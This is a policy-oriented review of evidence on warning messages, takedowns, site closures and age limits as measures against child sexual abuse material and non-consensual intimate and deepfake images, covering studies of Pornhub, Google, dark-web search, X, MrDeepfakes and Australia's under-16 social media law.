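The largest field study so far looked at Pornhub in the United Kingdom. From February 2021, users who searched for terms that suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material saw a warning. In March 2022 the site added reThink, a simple chatbot that told them such material was illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times up to August 2023.

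In a year of data, 2.18 million sessions on the site triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of them triggered only one. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* presents this as 82% of users not appearing to search for such images again. The foundation developed the chatbot, and its claim goes further than the data, which count sessions rather than people. Each session is tied to a cookie in one browser, so a man who searches on his phone and then on his laptop, or who opens a private window to try again, counts as two sessions. Each session could trigger a single warning and be mistaken for a user who stopped.

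The 82% figure also has no comparison group. In the upload experiment, 40% of men gave up without seeing a warning, so some of these users would have stopped without one too. Others never wanted the material, so the fact that they didn't search again doesn't show that the warning worked. Some had typed an ambiguous word, and one told the chatbot that he had searched by accident and asked how to get rid of it.

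The trend in searches is better evidence. In July 2021, with the warning alone, about 101 per 100,000 searches on the British site triggered it. In July 2022, with the chatbot as well, the figure was 80. When the site switched the chatbot off for most of July 2023, it was 88. That rise is what one would expect if the chatbot worked. But the site had also changed the wording of its warning twice in the previous two months, and after the chatbot came back the rate was not detectably different from the rate before its launch. The evaluation has no data from before February 2021, so it can't estimate the effect of the warning itself.

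Few people asked for help. The 2.8 million displays led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website directly from the chatbot, and 68 identified calls or chats with the helpline, or about one for every 41,000 displays. Some callers were panicking about the police, and others wanted technical help removing the warning. A few wanted help to change, and because the chatbot costs little to run, even a few such callers might justify it.

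Google offers a cleaner comparison, but it is between two messages. Since 2013, Google has shown a message above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material, and for most of that time the message mainly explained how to report such material. In February 2025, Google replaced it in several countries with one about the consequences of seeking the material, with direct links to confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine of these countries with five where Google showed no such message before or after.

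Umbach and her co-authors used difference-in-differences on more than a million search sessions. The share of sessions in which the user made a second such search fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the comparison countries, and by 5.6 points in an analysis restricted to Europe. These figures measure the effect of replacing an old warning with a better one, so the total effect of having a warning could be larger. Umbach and several of her co-authors worked for Google, and only Google holds the data.

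The effect grew slowly, which is a reason for caution. It became statistically significant about two weeks after the change and stabilized only after seven, whereas a message that stops people on the spot should reduce repeat searches from the first day. Perhaps regular searchers had to see it several times. But the two groups of countries may also have been diverging for other reasons, and the researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the change to check for this.

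The fifth week shows how easily news events can distort the comparison. After a former Danish politician was arrested over child sexual abuse material, many Danes searched Google to read about the case. Their searches resembled those of people who look for the material and stop after one attempt. As a result, more people in the comparison countries seemed to be stopping, and the effect of the new message seemed to shrink.

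Users were also more willing to seek help from Google than from Pornhub, though the difference was small in absolute terms. Users clicked on a link to a help service in 0.73% of sessions with the new message. In the United Kingdom, where the old message already had such a link, the share rose from 0.5% to 1.7%.

### Does the wording matter?

The biggest test of warning wording took place on the dark web, which people reach through Tor, software that hides their location. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web*, worked with a search engine there that blocks searches for child sexual abuse material and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help course. The search engine showed more than 3.1 million warnings over 140 days.

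For the second half of that period, the researchers replaced the usual warning with nine new ones. One was neutral, and the other eight covered the law, the harm to children, the searcher's ability to change, and his distress, with a positive and a negative version of each. The search engine showed one message a day in rotation, except on every tenth day, when it chose a message at random for each search. The random days matter most because chance alone decided who saw which message.

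Clicks on the help links rose from 8.7% of warnings before the warning page changed to 15.7% after. The neutral message reached 12.2% on the random days, so about half of the rise probably came from a simpler page that put the help link first, and the rest from the wording. The most successful message told people that searching for and viewing the images adds to the harm done to children. The odds of a click were 76% higher with this message than with the neutral one, so roughly one in five of these warnings led to a click.

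In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants thought that messages about self-control or distress would be the most likely to make someone seek help. On the dark web, however, the messages about distress did worst of the eight.

Although clicks rose, the share of searches that triggered a warning did not change detectably after the new messages appeared, and no message did better than another. The estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter in the odds of such a search to a rise of about an eighth. The search engine doesn't track individuals, so the researchers couldn't see whether the same person tried again.

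The best message may therefore depend on its purpose. In the Australian experiments, messages about the law reduced entry most, while the effect of harm messages was small enough to be due to chance. On the dark web, the harm message was best at getting people to click a link to help. Threats may also be less effective there because Tor users know that the police can't easily trace them, so a warning about tracing would not be very credible.

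### How long the effect lasts

None of these studies followed a person for long. The fake websites recorded a few clicks, Google's data covered one session at a time, and the dark-web data did not distinguish one person from another. The experiments therefore show that a warning can interrupt an act, but not that its effect lasts. A man who leaves a site may come back the next day, when the warning no longer surprises him.

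Some evidence suggests that people get used to warnings. Interest in the Pornhub chatbot's offer of help fell during the trial, most sharply after the first three months. Scanlan and his colleagues point out that many of the later "new" sessions probably came from people who had already seen the message. On the dark web, click rates showed no clear decline over 70 days of changing messages, but that is shorter than the three months before interest in the chatbot fell most sharply. *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report by Protect Children, the Finnish charity that took part in the dark-web study, recommends changing messages regularly. This is sensible and inexpensive, though no trial has compared changing messages with a fixed one over a year.

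The charity also surveyed more than 6,000 people who had searched for such material. Of those who had seen a warning, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The combined figure is weak evidence of how many stopped, because reflecting is much easier than changing. People who answer such a survey are also probably more troubled by their behaviour than those who ignore it.

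Some of those who seemed to stop must have gone elsewhere. Umbach and her colleagues concede that they cannot tell a user who gives up from one who ends his Google session and opens a Tor browser. Sexual deepfakes carry the same risk. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found more sharing and more requests on other forums after a major site closed. But a warning is less likely than a closure to displace abuse, because a closure sends away even the most determined users, while a warning mostly stops people who were hesitating.

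Warnings could conceivably make things worse. The Next Web (2024) reported research on digital piracy in which threatening messages increased piracy among the men who already approved of it most. A message explaining the damage to creators had no effect on anyone. The fake-website experiments found a clear benefit on average, but they did not measure the men's attitudes, so they could have missed a small group who reacted with defiance.

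The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Preventing child sexual abuse material offending*, a review of the wider field, found 74 initiatives in 16 countries, including helplines, therapy, online courses and campaigns, but only 34 eligible studies of how they worked. It rated the evaluations aimed specifically at child sexual abuse material as promising but methodologically limited. It also found that programmes designed for people who abuse children in person do not necessarily reduce the use of such material. If a measure can fail to carry over between two such closely related offences, one that works against child sexual abuse material may not work against sexual images of adults.

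### Warnings about sexual images of adults

The upload experiment comes closest of all this evidence to image-based abuse between adults, because the men thought they were being asked for a picture of a woman they had access to. It gives some hope that a warning would make a man hesitate before posting his ex-girlfriend's picture or uploading a colleague's photo to a nudify tool. A warning could also inform young people who don't know that this is a crime.

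The motives of people who request sexual deepfakes are a reason to expect less from warnings. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online extremism and abuse, analysed such requests and found that control and power were more fundamental motives than sexual gratification. Publicly humiliating the target was a common aim. The most successful message on the dark web described the harm to the victim, but that kind of message might not deter a man who wants to humiliate a woman, and might even encourage him.

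A warning about the law would be a better choice for him, but it works only if he believes it, and convictions are so rare that he may not believe it for long. A warning about something the platform can do itself, such as closing his account, might be more convincing because the platform can make sure it happens.

Researchers have started to design warnings for this purpose. *Think Twice Before You Search* (Nagaraj Rao and Thakur, November 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, proposes messages for people who search for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones. It describes the use of search to find such images as under-studied, and it does not test its designs in a trial. According to the Center's *CDT Releases New Reports Geared Towards Online Safety* (2025), the report grew out of a working group that includes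 major technology companies, so the companies able to run a trial have already discussed the idea.

Some platforms already use such warnings but have not published evidence that they work. Pornhub shows deterrence messages for searches that suggest an interest in non-consensual intimate images, but the evaluation by Scanlan and his colleagues covered only searches for child sexual abuse material. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines a site where users offer rewards for AI-made images. On some requests for the likeness of a real person, the site displays a notice that only non-sexual images are allowed and that the person depicted can ask for the request to be removed. The study measured how consistently the notice appeared, but not whether it deterred anyone.

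A company that runs a general AI image tool could settle much of this quickly. The tool would refuse all requests for sexual images of real people, and the company would randomly assign users who made them to see a refusal with no explanation, a sentence about the law or a sentence about the person in the photo. It could then count how many users in each group tried again with different wording over the following month. Because people usually sign in to such tools, the company could follow accounts, which neither Google nor Pornhub could do in these studies. If 40% tried again after a plain refusal, about 1,500 users in each group would give the company a good chance of detecting a fall to 35%.

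Such a trial would not reach people who go straight to a nudify tool. The tool's operator makes money from the act a warning is meant to prevent, so has no reason to show one. A warning would have to reach those users earlier, when they search for the tool or see an advert for it.

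## What happens when images are taken down and abusive sites are closed?

Platforms can delete an intimate image within a day when the law requires it, but the victim usually has to find the image first, and deleting one copy leaves copies elsewhere online. Closing a site removes its archive, but some of its users move to other sites. After the best-known deepfake pornography site closed in May 2025, posting rose on three other forums, though the closure probably caused only part of that rise. Nobody seems to have measured whether a takedown law or a closure reduced the number of people whose images circulate.

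### Reporting a picture

A takedown usually starts when the victim learns that the picture is online. She may find it in a search or hear about it from a friend, and some women pay a service to scan the web for copies, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. Then she has to find the right form on every site that carries it.

*Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 platforms and found that only 24 let users report a particular picture or video. Only seven of those had an option specifically for image-based abuse. On the others, victims had to choose a category such as nudity or describe the problem in a text box. The sample included some sites that existed to share intimate images without consent, so mainstream platforms were probably better than these figures suggest.

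The forms have improved since then. In May 2026, Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* listed options for reporting fake intimate images on Discord and Google Search, among others. Bluesky still took such reports only from people who had logged in, so victims needed an account to report. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025) is based on interviews with 13 victims, who found reporting hostile, opaque and seldom effective.

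### Deciding whether to remove it

A moderator can't tell from a nude picture of an adult whether the person shown agreed to its publication. Child sexual abuse material is illegal regardless of consent, but pictures of adult victims appear alongside pictures that other adults posted willingly. X, formerly Twitter, has explicitly allowed consensual nudity since January 2024, so its moderators often have little evidence beyond the complainant's word.

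Li and colleagues tested what X does with such complaints. To avoid exposing a real victim, they used AI to generate nude pictures of five women who don't exist, and used facial recognition and reverse-image searches to check that the pictures resembled no real person. They posted all five from each of ten new accounts. Posing as the women, the researchers reported 25 of the 50 posts as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules forbid. They reported the other 25 as breaches of copyright under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly.

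X removed all 25 of the pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. The 25 pictures in the other reports were all still up three weeks later, and X had taken no action against the accounts. X removed the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, so the 25 copyright reports are more like five decisions. Even so, a result of five out of five against none out of five would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

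*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the lead researcher's conclusion: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Legal pressure is the most likely explanation for the difference, but the copyright reports also contained more information, including a link to the original picture and a formal legal statement. In a trial run, X had responded to a shorter copyright complaint by asking for more details, so part of the difference may come from how easy each claim was to check. The audit also covers only one platform, and nobody seems to have repeated it since the law changed in 2026.

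Copyright is a poor remedy for most victims. The copyright belongs to whoever took the picture, so a woman can claim her own selfie but not a video that her boyfriend filmed secretly. X also sends the complaint, including the complainant's name and contact details, to the person who posted the picture, so a woman hiding from a violent ex-partner could hardly file one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Law of One's Own* that Congress designed the law for copyright holders.

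### Stopping the next copy

Before the audit, Li and colleagues also found that when they reported one copy of a picture, the other copies stayed up, even if the same account had posted them. A victim whose picture has spread to 40 accounts would have to file 40 reports and keep watching for new copies.

Hash matching is meant to spare her this. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) explain in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* how it works in NCMEC's Take It Down service, which is for pictures of people under 18 and has no connection with the American law of the same name:

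1. The user selects the picture on her own phone or computer.
2. Her device converts it into a hash, a string of ones and zeros that depends on how the picture looks. The picture itself never leaves the device.
3. The service adds the hash to a list that it shares with participating platforms, which include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and OnlyFans.
4. Each platform computes the hash of every picture that someone uploads and compares it with the list.

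Two hashes can match without being identical. Suppose a hash had only eight digits, and the victim's picture produced 10110010 while an uploaded picture produced 10110110. They differ in one digit out of eight, or 12.5%. If the platform counts any difference under 15% as a match, it catches the upload. This tolerance lets it recognise a picture that someone has resized or saved in another format. A stricter limit would miss more altered copies, and a looser one would flag more unrelated pictures.

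StopNCII does the same for adults. Both services have a big advantage over reporting forms because a victim can submit a hash before anyone has posted the picture, for example when an ex-partner is threatening to post it.

Take It Down received more than 48,000 reports in 2023, covering 89,000 hashes. These figures show that young people use it, but they don't measure how many uploads it has blocked, which we would need to know to judge its effect.

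Hash matching works only on platforms that take part, and the sites that exist to share such pictures have no reason to. Platforms can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, so those can be scanned only on the phone itself, which Apple proposed in 2021 and dropped after privacy groups objected. Someone can also defeat the match by altering the picture enough. The victim needs a copy of the picture to make a hash, so a girl who has only heard that boys in her class are passing round a fake nude of her can't submit one until she gets the picture.

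Hashing also carries a privacy risk that the services have not always made clear. Take It Down's website told users that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues recovered rough likenesses from hashes, with recognisable hair and face shapes, though they used ordinary photographs of celebrities, not nudes. An outsider would first need to obtain the hashes. For most victims that risk is probably smaller than the risk of the picture spreading, but the services should guard the hashes almost as carefully as the pictures, as Hawkes and colleagues recommend.

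### How much speed matters

Removing a picture weeks after it was posted achieves little if it does its damage on the first day. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the European Union's database of moderation decisions to work out how long illegal content stayed up in 2024. The study covered about 510,000 removals from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, four fifths of them from YouTube. It left out X because that platform's data looked suspicious. Typical delays between posting and removal ranged from days to weeks, depending on the platform, and some content stayed up for up to a year.

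The researchers then simulated a social network of about 10,000 accounts, in which posts spread from feed to feed and the platform removed illegal ones at random at a chosen average speed. The share of illegal posts still online after *t* days is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average delay in days. With an average delay of one day, about 14% are still up after two days. With an average of 14 days, 87% are. In the simulation, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw illegal content, while removal after more than a couple of weeks barely reduced it.

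The result is a reasonable guide to viral posts but a weaker one to intimate images. The simulation assumes that users find illegal posts as appealing as any others, and the data cover every kind of illegal content, including pirated films. An intimate picture can also do harm without going viral. Ten views are enough to harm a woman if the viewers are her colleagues, and a picture that appears in a search for her name can hurt her years later. Slow removal therefore helps her more than the simulation implies, though fast removal is still much better.

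### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Until 2026, American law required platforms to remove pirated songs but not intimate images of adults. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, changed that. Its ban on publishing such images took effect immediately, and platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal. Platforms must remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. The Act covers both real and AI-made images.

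The Take It Down Act applies to services that mainly provide a forum for what users post, which probably includes messaging and gaming services as well as social media, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*. The Act's deadline looks achievable, since X took about 20 hours on average to handle the copyright reports in the audit.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the Act and can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It opened a complaints website on the day the duty began, and its chairman had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty (full list in FTC (2026)). Within days the agency sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudify tools and had no process for removal requests. According to the letter's template, the warning is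 not a formal finding that a company has broken the law. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, which tells victims to complain if they get no response within 48 hours.

By early December 2026, the agency did not seem to have sued or fined any platform under the rule. Platforms may be complying, or investigations may take longer than six months. The best evidence would come from repeating the 2024 audit of X with the same kind of pictures and the same reports of non-consensual nudity. The main difference would be that the law now backs those reports. Until someone does this, it is only a reasonable guess that the 48-hour rule has made platforms respond faster.

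The Act also leaves some problems unsolved. It requires platforms to remove identical copies, so a cropped or edited version may need a new request. The agency's chairman asked the 15 companies to consider using hash matching and sharing hashes with NCMEC and StopNCII (*May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*), but the Act doesn't require either. The victim still has to search for the pictures, file the requests and repeat this when a copy appears on another site, as the audit's lead researcher told Hindi.

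A site outside the United States may ignore the rule. A 48-hour deadline is too slow for a forum where posts disappear after a few days, because anyone who wanted the picture has already saved it by then.

### The over-removal objection

Critics of fast-removal laws worry that platforms will delete lawful material to be safe, and platforms do have an incentive to. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a one in ten chance that a request is genuine. If ignoring a genuine request could cost up to $53,088, the expected cost of leaving the picture up is about $5,300. Deleting it costs the company almost nothing, and the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. This calculation overstates the company's risk, since the agency is unlikely to seek the maximum for a single mistake, but a cautious legal department will still prefer deletion.

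Takedowns could harm adults who post nude pictures of themselves by choice and reporters who publish newsworthy images. Someone could file a false request to silence an ex-partner or a rival. The audit's lead researcher wants legally enforceable removal but also expects "collateral damage".

Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content, and critics called it both too strict and not strict enough. The European Union's later rules set no fixed deadline and require platforms to act "expeditiously". Truong and colleagues favour faster removal but accept that it can be less accurate.

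Good estimates of how often platforms delete the wrong thing are hard to find. Truong and colleagues cite a survey of Facebook and YouTube comments in Germany, France and Sweden in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were legal, depending on the country and platform. Not all of these were mistakes by the platforms, because some people had deleted their own comments, and a legal insult may still break a platform's rules.

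Reversed decisions are a better measure of mistakes, though they are available only for child sexual exploitation. Meta reversed 3.1% of its content removals in that category in 2023, and Pinterest reversed 12.8% of its account closures, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*. These rates leave out mistakes that nobody appealed. Consent between adults is harder to judge than child abuse, so the error rate under the 48-hour rule could be higher.

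For intimate images, though, leaving an abusive picture up is a much worse mistake than removing a lawful one. A platform can restore a lawful picture when someone asks for it back, but a woman whose picture stays up can't make the people who saw it forget it. That justifies erring on the side of removal, provided that users can appeal and platforms publish how often they restore pictures. The argument is much weaker for political speech, where a delay of a few days can matter a great deal.

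### Deleting in bulk

A platform can also act without waiting for victims to report videos. In December 2020 a New York Times column described videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub, and Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site. Days later Pornhub took down every video from uploaders whose identity it had not verified, about 10 million videos and most of its library.

The mass deletion spared victims the work of finding and reporting each video, and requiring uploaders to identify themselves made re-uploading harder. But the deletion also removed a very large number of lawful videos along with the abusive ones. The number of deleted videos doesn't show how many were abusive, or how many users posted again on other sites. Verifying the uploader also doesn't establish that everyone else in the video agreed to its publication.

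The episode does show how much payment companies can achieve against a business that wants to keep taking cards, but they have less power over sites with other income. Research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review found that sites and creators who lost a source of money often turned to cryptocurrency or less scrupulous advertisers.

### What closing a site can move

Reddit banned its main forum for deepfake pornography in February 2018. About a week later, someone launched MrDeepfakes, a site for the same material. It ran for seven years and became one of the largest hubs for sexual deepfakes. On 5 May 2025 it shut down, with a notice that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service.

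After Reddit banned its deepfake forum, the abuse moved to a more specialised site, but this doesn't show that the ban failed. To judge the ban, one would have to know how much deepfake pornography people would have made and seen if Reddit had kept the forum open, where millions of ordinary users might have come across it.

An example with invented numbers shows what a researcher has to count. Suppose people share 1,000 abusive posts a week on one site and 3,000 on all the others, and then the first site closes.

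| | Posts per week |
|---|---|
| Removed with the closed site | −1,000 |
| Reappear on other sites | +600 |
| Posted by new users whom the publicity drew in | +150 |
| Net change | −250 |

The closure cut abusive posts by 250 a week, or about 6%. A researcher who counted posts only on the surviving sites would see a rise of 750 a week, or 25%, and might report that the closure had backfired. Abusive posts would have increased overall only if the posts that reappeared and the posts by new users together exceeded the 1,000 a week lost from the closed site.

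Growth unrelated to the closure makes this harder. If the other sites were going to gain 400 posts a week anyway because AI tools were improving, the researcher would see them gain 1,150. The total would rise from 4,000 to 4,150, which would look like proof that the closure failed, even though the total would have reached 4,400 without it.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tried to estimate what happened on other sites after MrDeepfakes closed. They studied 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, and two large pornography forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They collected weekly post counts from November 2024 to September 2025. On A and B they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who posted after not having done so for two months.

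The study treated two events as one shock. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, making it all but certain to become law, and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. For each category that carried deepfakes, the study built a synthetic control from the other pornographic categories on the same site, then measured the average weekly gap between the category and its control over the next 23 weeks.

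They then ran the same procedure on each of the other categories and ranked all 27 by how much worse the synthetic control fitted after the event than before it. If the deepfake category ranks first, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

| Site and measure | Average gap per week | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, posts on a request board | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, posts in the deepfake category | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
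| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts labelled AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of such posts | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, posts labelled as fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, posts about celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Activity rose clearly on five measures, and the other two showed no detectable change. The increase was large on Website A, in a category that averaged about 1,500 posts a week over the whole study. The 4chan result is weaker than its ranking suggests. With only ten boards to compare, 0.100 is the lowest p-value the test could produce, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

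Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts on 4chan's request board and found that 86% asked for a sexual deepfake. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as their girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the coming law and the closure mainly moved activity from site to site and did not suppress it. There is good evidence that the abuse continued and that neither scared these forums' users into stopping. It is much less clear that these events caused the increase.

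On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The researchers reran the analysis starting from 16 March, the deadline for sites to complete a risk assessment under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap in posts hardly changed, at 763 a week, but the deepfake category now stood out about eight times as sharply from its synthetic control. The main analysis had therefore counted part of the rise as belonging to the normal period before the event. The researchers suggest that users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one, but something else may have caused the rise.

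An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April. The site returned three days before the House vote, so users were still coming back during the weeks that should show the law's effect. The request board recovered faster than the other boards, which might be because of the law and the closure, or just because its users were keener to return.

A third explanation, which may be the most important, is that AI image tools improved and spread quickly in 2025. That would increase posts of AI-made pictures and leave other categories alone. The method can't rule this out, because a synthetic control assumes that deepfake categories would otherwise have kept moving in step with ordinary pornography. The test against other categories doesn't help, because none of them depended on AI tools to the same extent. Website B's AI label can also include pictures of people who don't exist, so more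 posts under that label may not mean more victims.

The increase also seems too large to have come mainly from MrDeepfakes contributors moving to other sites. Over its seven years, MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts, or about 130 a week on average, from 1,880 contributors. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week and, over 23 weeks, about 2,500 more newly active contributors than its synthetic control. Even if every MrDeepfakes contributor had moved to Website A, they could not account for that increase. MrDeepfakes may have been busier at the end, and some of its many viewers may have begun to post elsewhere, but most of the increase probably came from new users or from growth that would have happened anyway.

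The study also provides little evidence about how the TAKE IT DOWN Act works in practice, because it tested only the effects of the law's announcement and the loss of one site. The Act didn't require platforms to remove anything until May 2026, eight months after the data end, and the researchers found no sign that any of the three sites was taking deepfakes down during the study.

The duty may matter more on some of these sites than on others. Website B seems to respond to removal requests and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers that have asked it not to host their material. Website A appears to ignore all requests, and its hosting records point to Belize.

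*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make sexual deepfakes, reports that members seem to know the Act applies only to platforms and the people who share the images. Those who teach the techniques, advertise services or request pictures therefore continue.

### Closures that reduced activity

The closest parallel is FOSTA-SESTA, a pair of American bills against online sex trafficking that Congress passed in 2018. Two large sex advertising sites stopped operating within about two weeks. Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022), whose work Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarise, found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visitors increased significantly on foreign sites beyond the reach of American law.

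Displacement was especially likely there, because sellers depended on the advertisements for their income and had to advertise somewhere. People who post deepfakes for status or amusement have less at stake, so more of them might stop posting when a site closes. But the FOSTA-SESTA study, unlike the research on MrDeepfakes, also covered offline harm. A repeated survey could do the same for image-based abuse.

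Other closures did reduce harmful activity. After Reddit banned several hateful communities in 2015, more of their members than expected left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80% (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017). The forums they moved to on Reddit did not become noticeably more hateful. The study shows that the ban worked on Reddit, but it doesn't show what the people who left did on other sites.

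In a 2021 study, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two banned Reddit communities to their new websites. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, although members of one became more toxic. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2024) examined a campaign in which several technology companies withdrew their services from a harassment forum. The forum returned after weeks of interruptions, but with about half its former activity.

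These cases suggest that a closure can shrink a community even when its most committed members regroup. People who join a forum because it is convenient may not follow it to a new address, and a site that loses its place in search results attracts fewer newcomers. Closing MrDeepfakes probably had some of this effect, since the site had been the top search result for sexual deepfakes of celebrities. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could not have seen it in their data, which count only people who post, not viewers. A fall in casual viewers would matter to the women in the videos, even if the men who make the videos had only changed sites.

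The timing of closures probably also matters. MrDeepfakes opened about a week after Reddit's ban, when its future users were looking for a new place to meet. Companies that host, fund or list such sites could watch for replacements in the weeks after a closure and act before a new one builds an archive and an audience. A single provider's decision was apparently enough to end MrDeepfakes after seven years, so withdrawing service from a site a few weeks old should be no harder. Nobody seems to have tested whether doing this repeatedly weakens a community or just teaches it to move faster.

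## Does keeping children off social media or phones reduce the abuse?

Unlike closing a site, an age limit keeps only children off it, including those who would have bullied others there. Australia has gone furthest. Since 10 December 2025, it has required social media companies to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Nobody yet knows whether this has reduced cyberbullying or image-based abuse. The first months were unlikely to show an effect, because about seven in ten of the children who had accounts still had one three months later. Children's beliefs about how many of their peers use social media changed more than their own use did. School phone bans are older and easier to enforce, and studies in Norway and Spain link them with less bullying, though the wider evidence is mixed.

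### What the law asks of platforms

The Australian law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, and neither children nor parents face any penalty. The online safety regulator, eSafety, considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Messaging services and online games are largely exempt. Children can still watch videos on some of the ten platforms without logging in.

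Even if every platform complied, the law would probably do more against cyberbullying than against the sharing of intimate pictures. Classmates can't post insults on a child's account if the child doesn't have one. But a 17-year-old can post a picture of a 14-year-old girl who has never used the site, and boys her own age can share it in a group chat. Not having an account would only make her less likely to see the picture.

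A company can't rely on the age a user types in. The regulator's guidance describes a series of checks, each used when the previous one leaves doubt. A platform might start by looking at the account's behaviour, then use facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from an image of their face, and finally check a bank record or identity document. The maximum fine was originally A$49.5 million.

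### How children kept their accounts

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to eSafety's compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15, and about half had an account when eSafety surveyed them. The total is therefore more than four accounts for each child who had one, and it does not show that nearly all of them lost access. Many of the accounts must have been duplicates or long abandoned, and some platforms also counted children they had blocked from services those children had never tried.

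Meta's later figures are just as hard to interpret. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by August 2026. By early December, Meta put the figure at 1,536,000, according to *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (The Straits Times, 2026). The increase may reflect a more thorough search by Meta, or the removal of new accounts that the same children had opened.

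The checks had several weaknesses. At least one platform wrote to users who had already given an age under 16 to say they could take an age check if that age was wrong. Many 14- and 15-year-olds would try, and some passed because facial age estimation makes more mistakes near the age limit. Other platforms let users take the same test ten times or more, although good practice is at most five.

A child who can try repeatedly is much more likely to pass. Suppose the software wrongly judges a particular 15-year-old to be 16 or over on one try in five. If the tries were independent, her chance of passing at least once would be 67% after five tries (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% after ten. Real tries aren't independent, because her face is the same each time, but she can change the lighting or her make-up.

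Parents also had trouble getting accounts closed. Some platforms asked for proof that the person reporting was the child's parent, such as a lawyer's letter, and others closed an account only if a moderator saw signs of the child's age in it. Most platforms did not independently check age at sign-up. If a child gave her true date of birth, some blocked her for only a few hours, and she could sign up the next day with an earlier date.

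eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of a two-year evaluation, asked 357 children who still had an account why they did. They could give several reasons:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
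| A parent helped them get round the check | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7.4% |

Few children had to make an effort to get around the restrictions, so the low figures for tricks and VPNs might rise a good deal if platforms checked everyone's age properly.

### Three months later

Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation. The regulator recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with one parent, in November and December 2025, before the law took effect. It went back to about a thousand of them in March and April 2026, and its results cover the 803 who were still under 16.

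| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Child played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Parent did not know that the child used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The row on parents covers only children who had used social media in the past four weeks.

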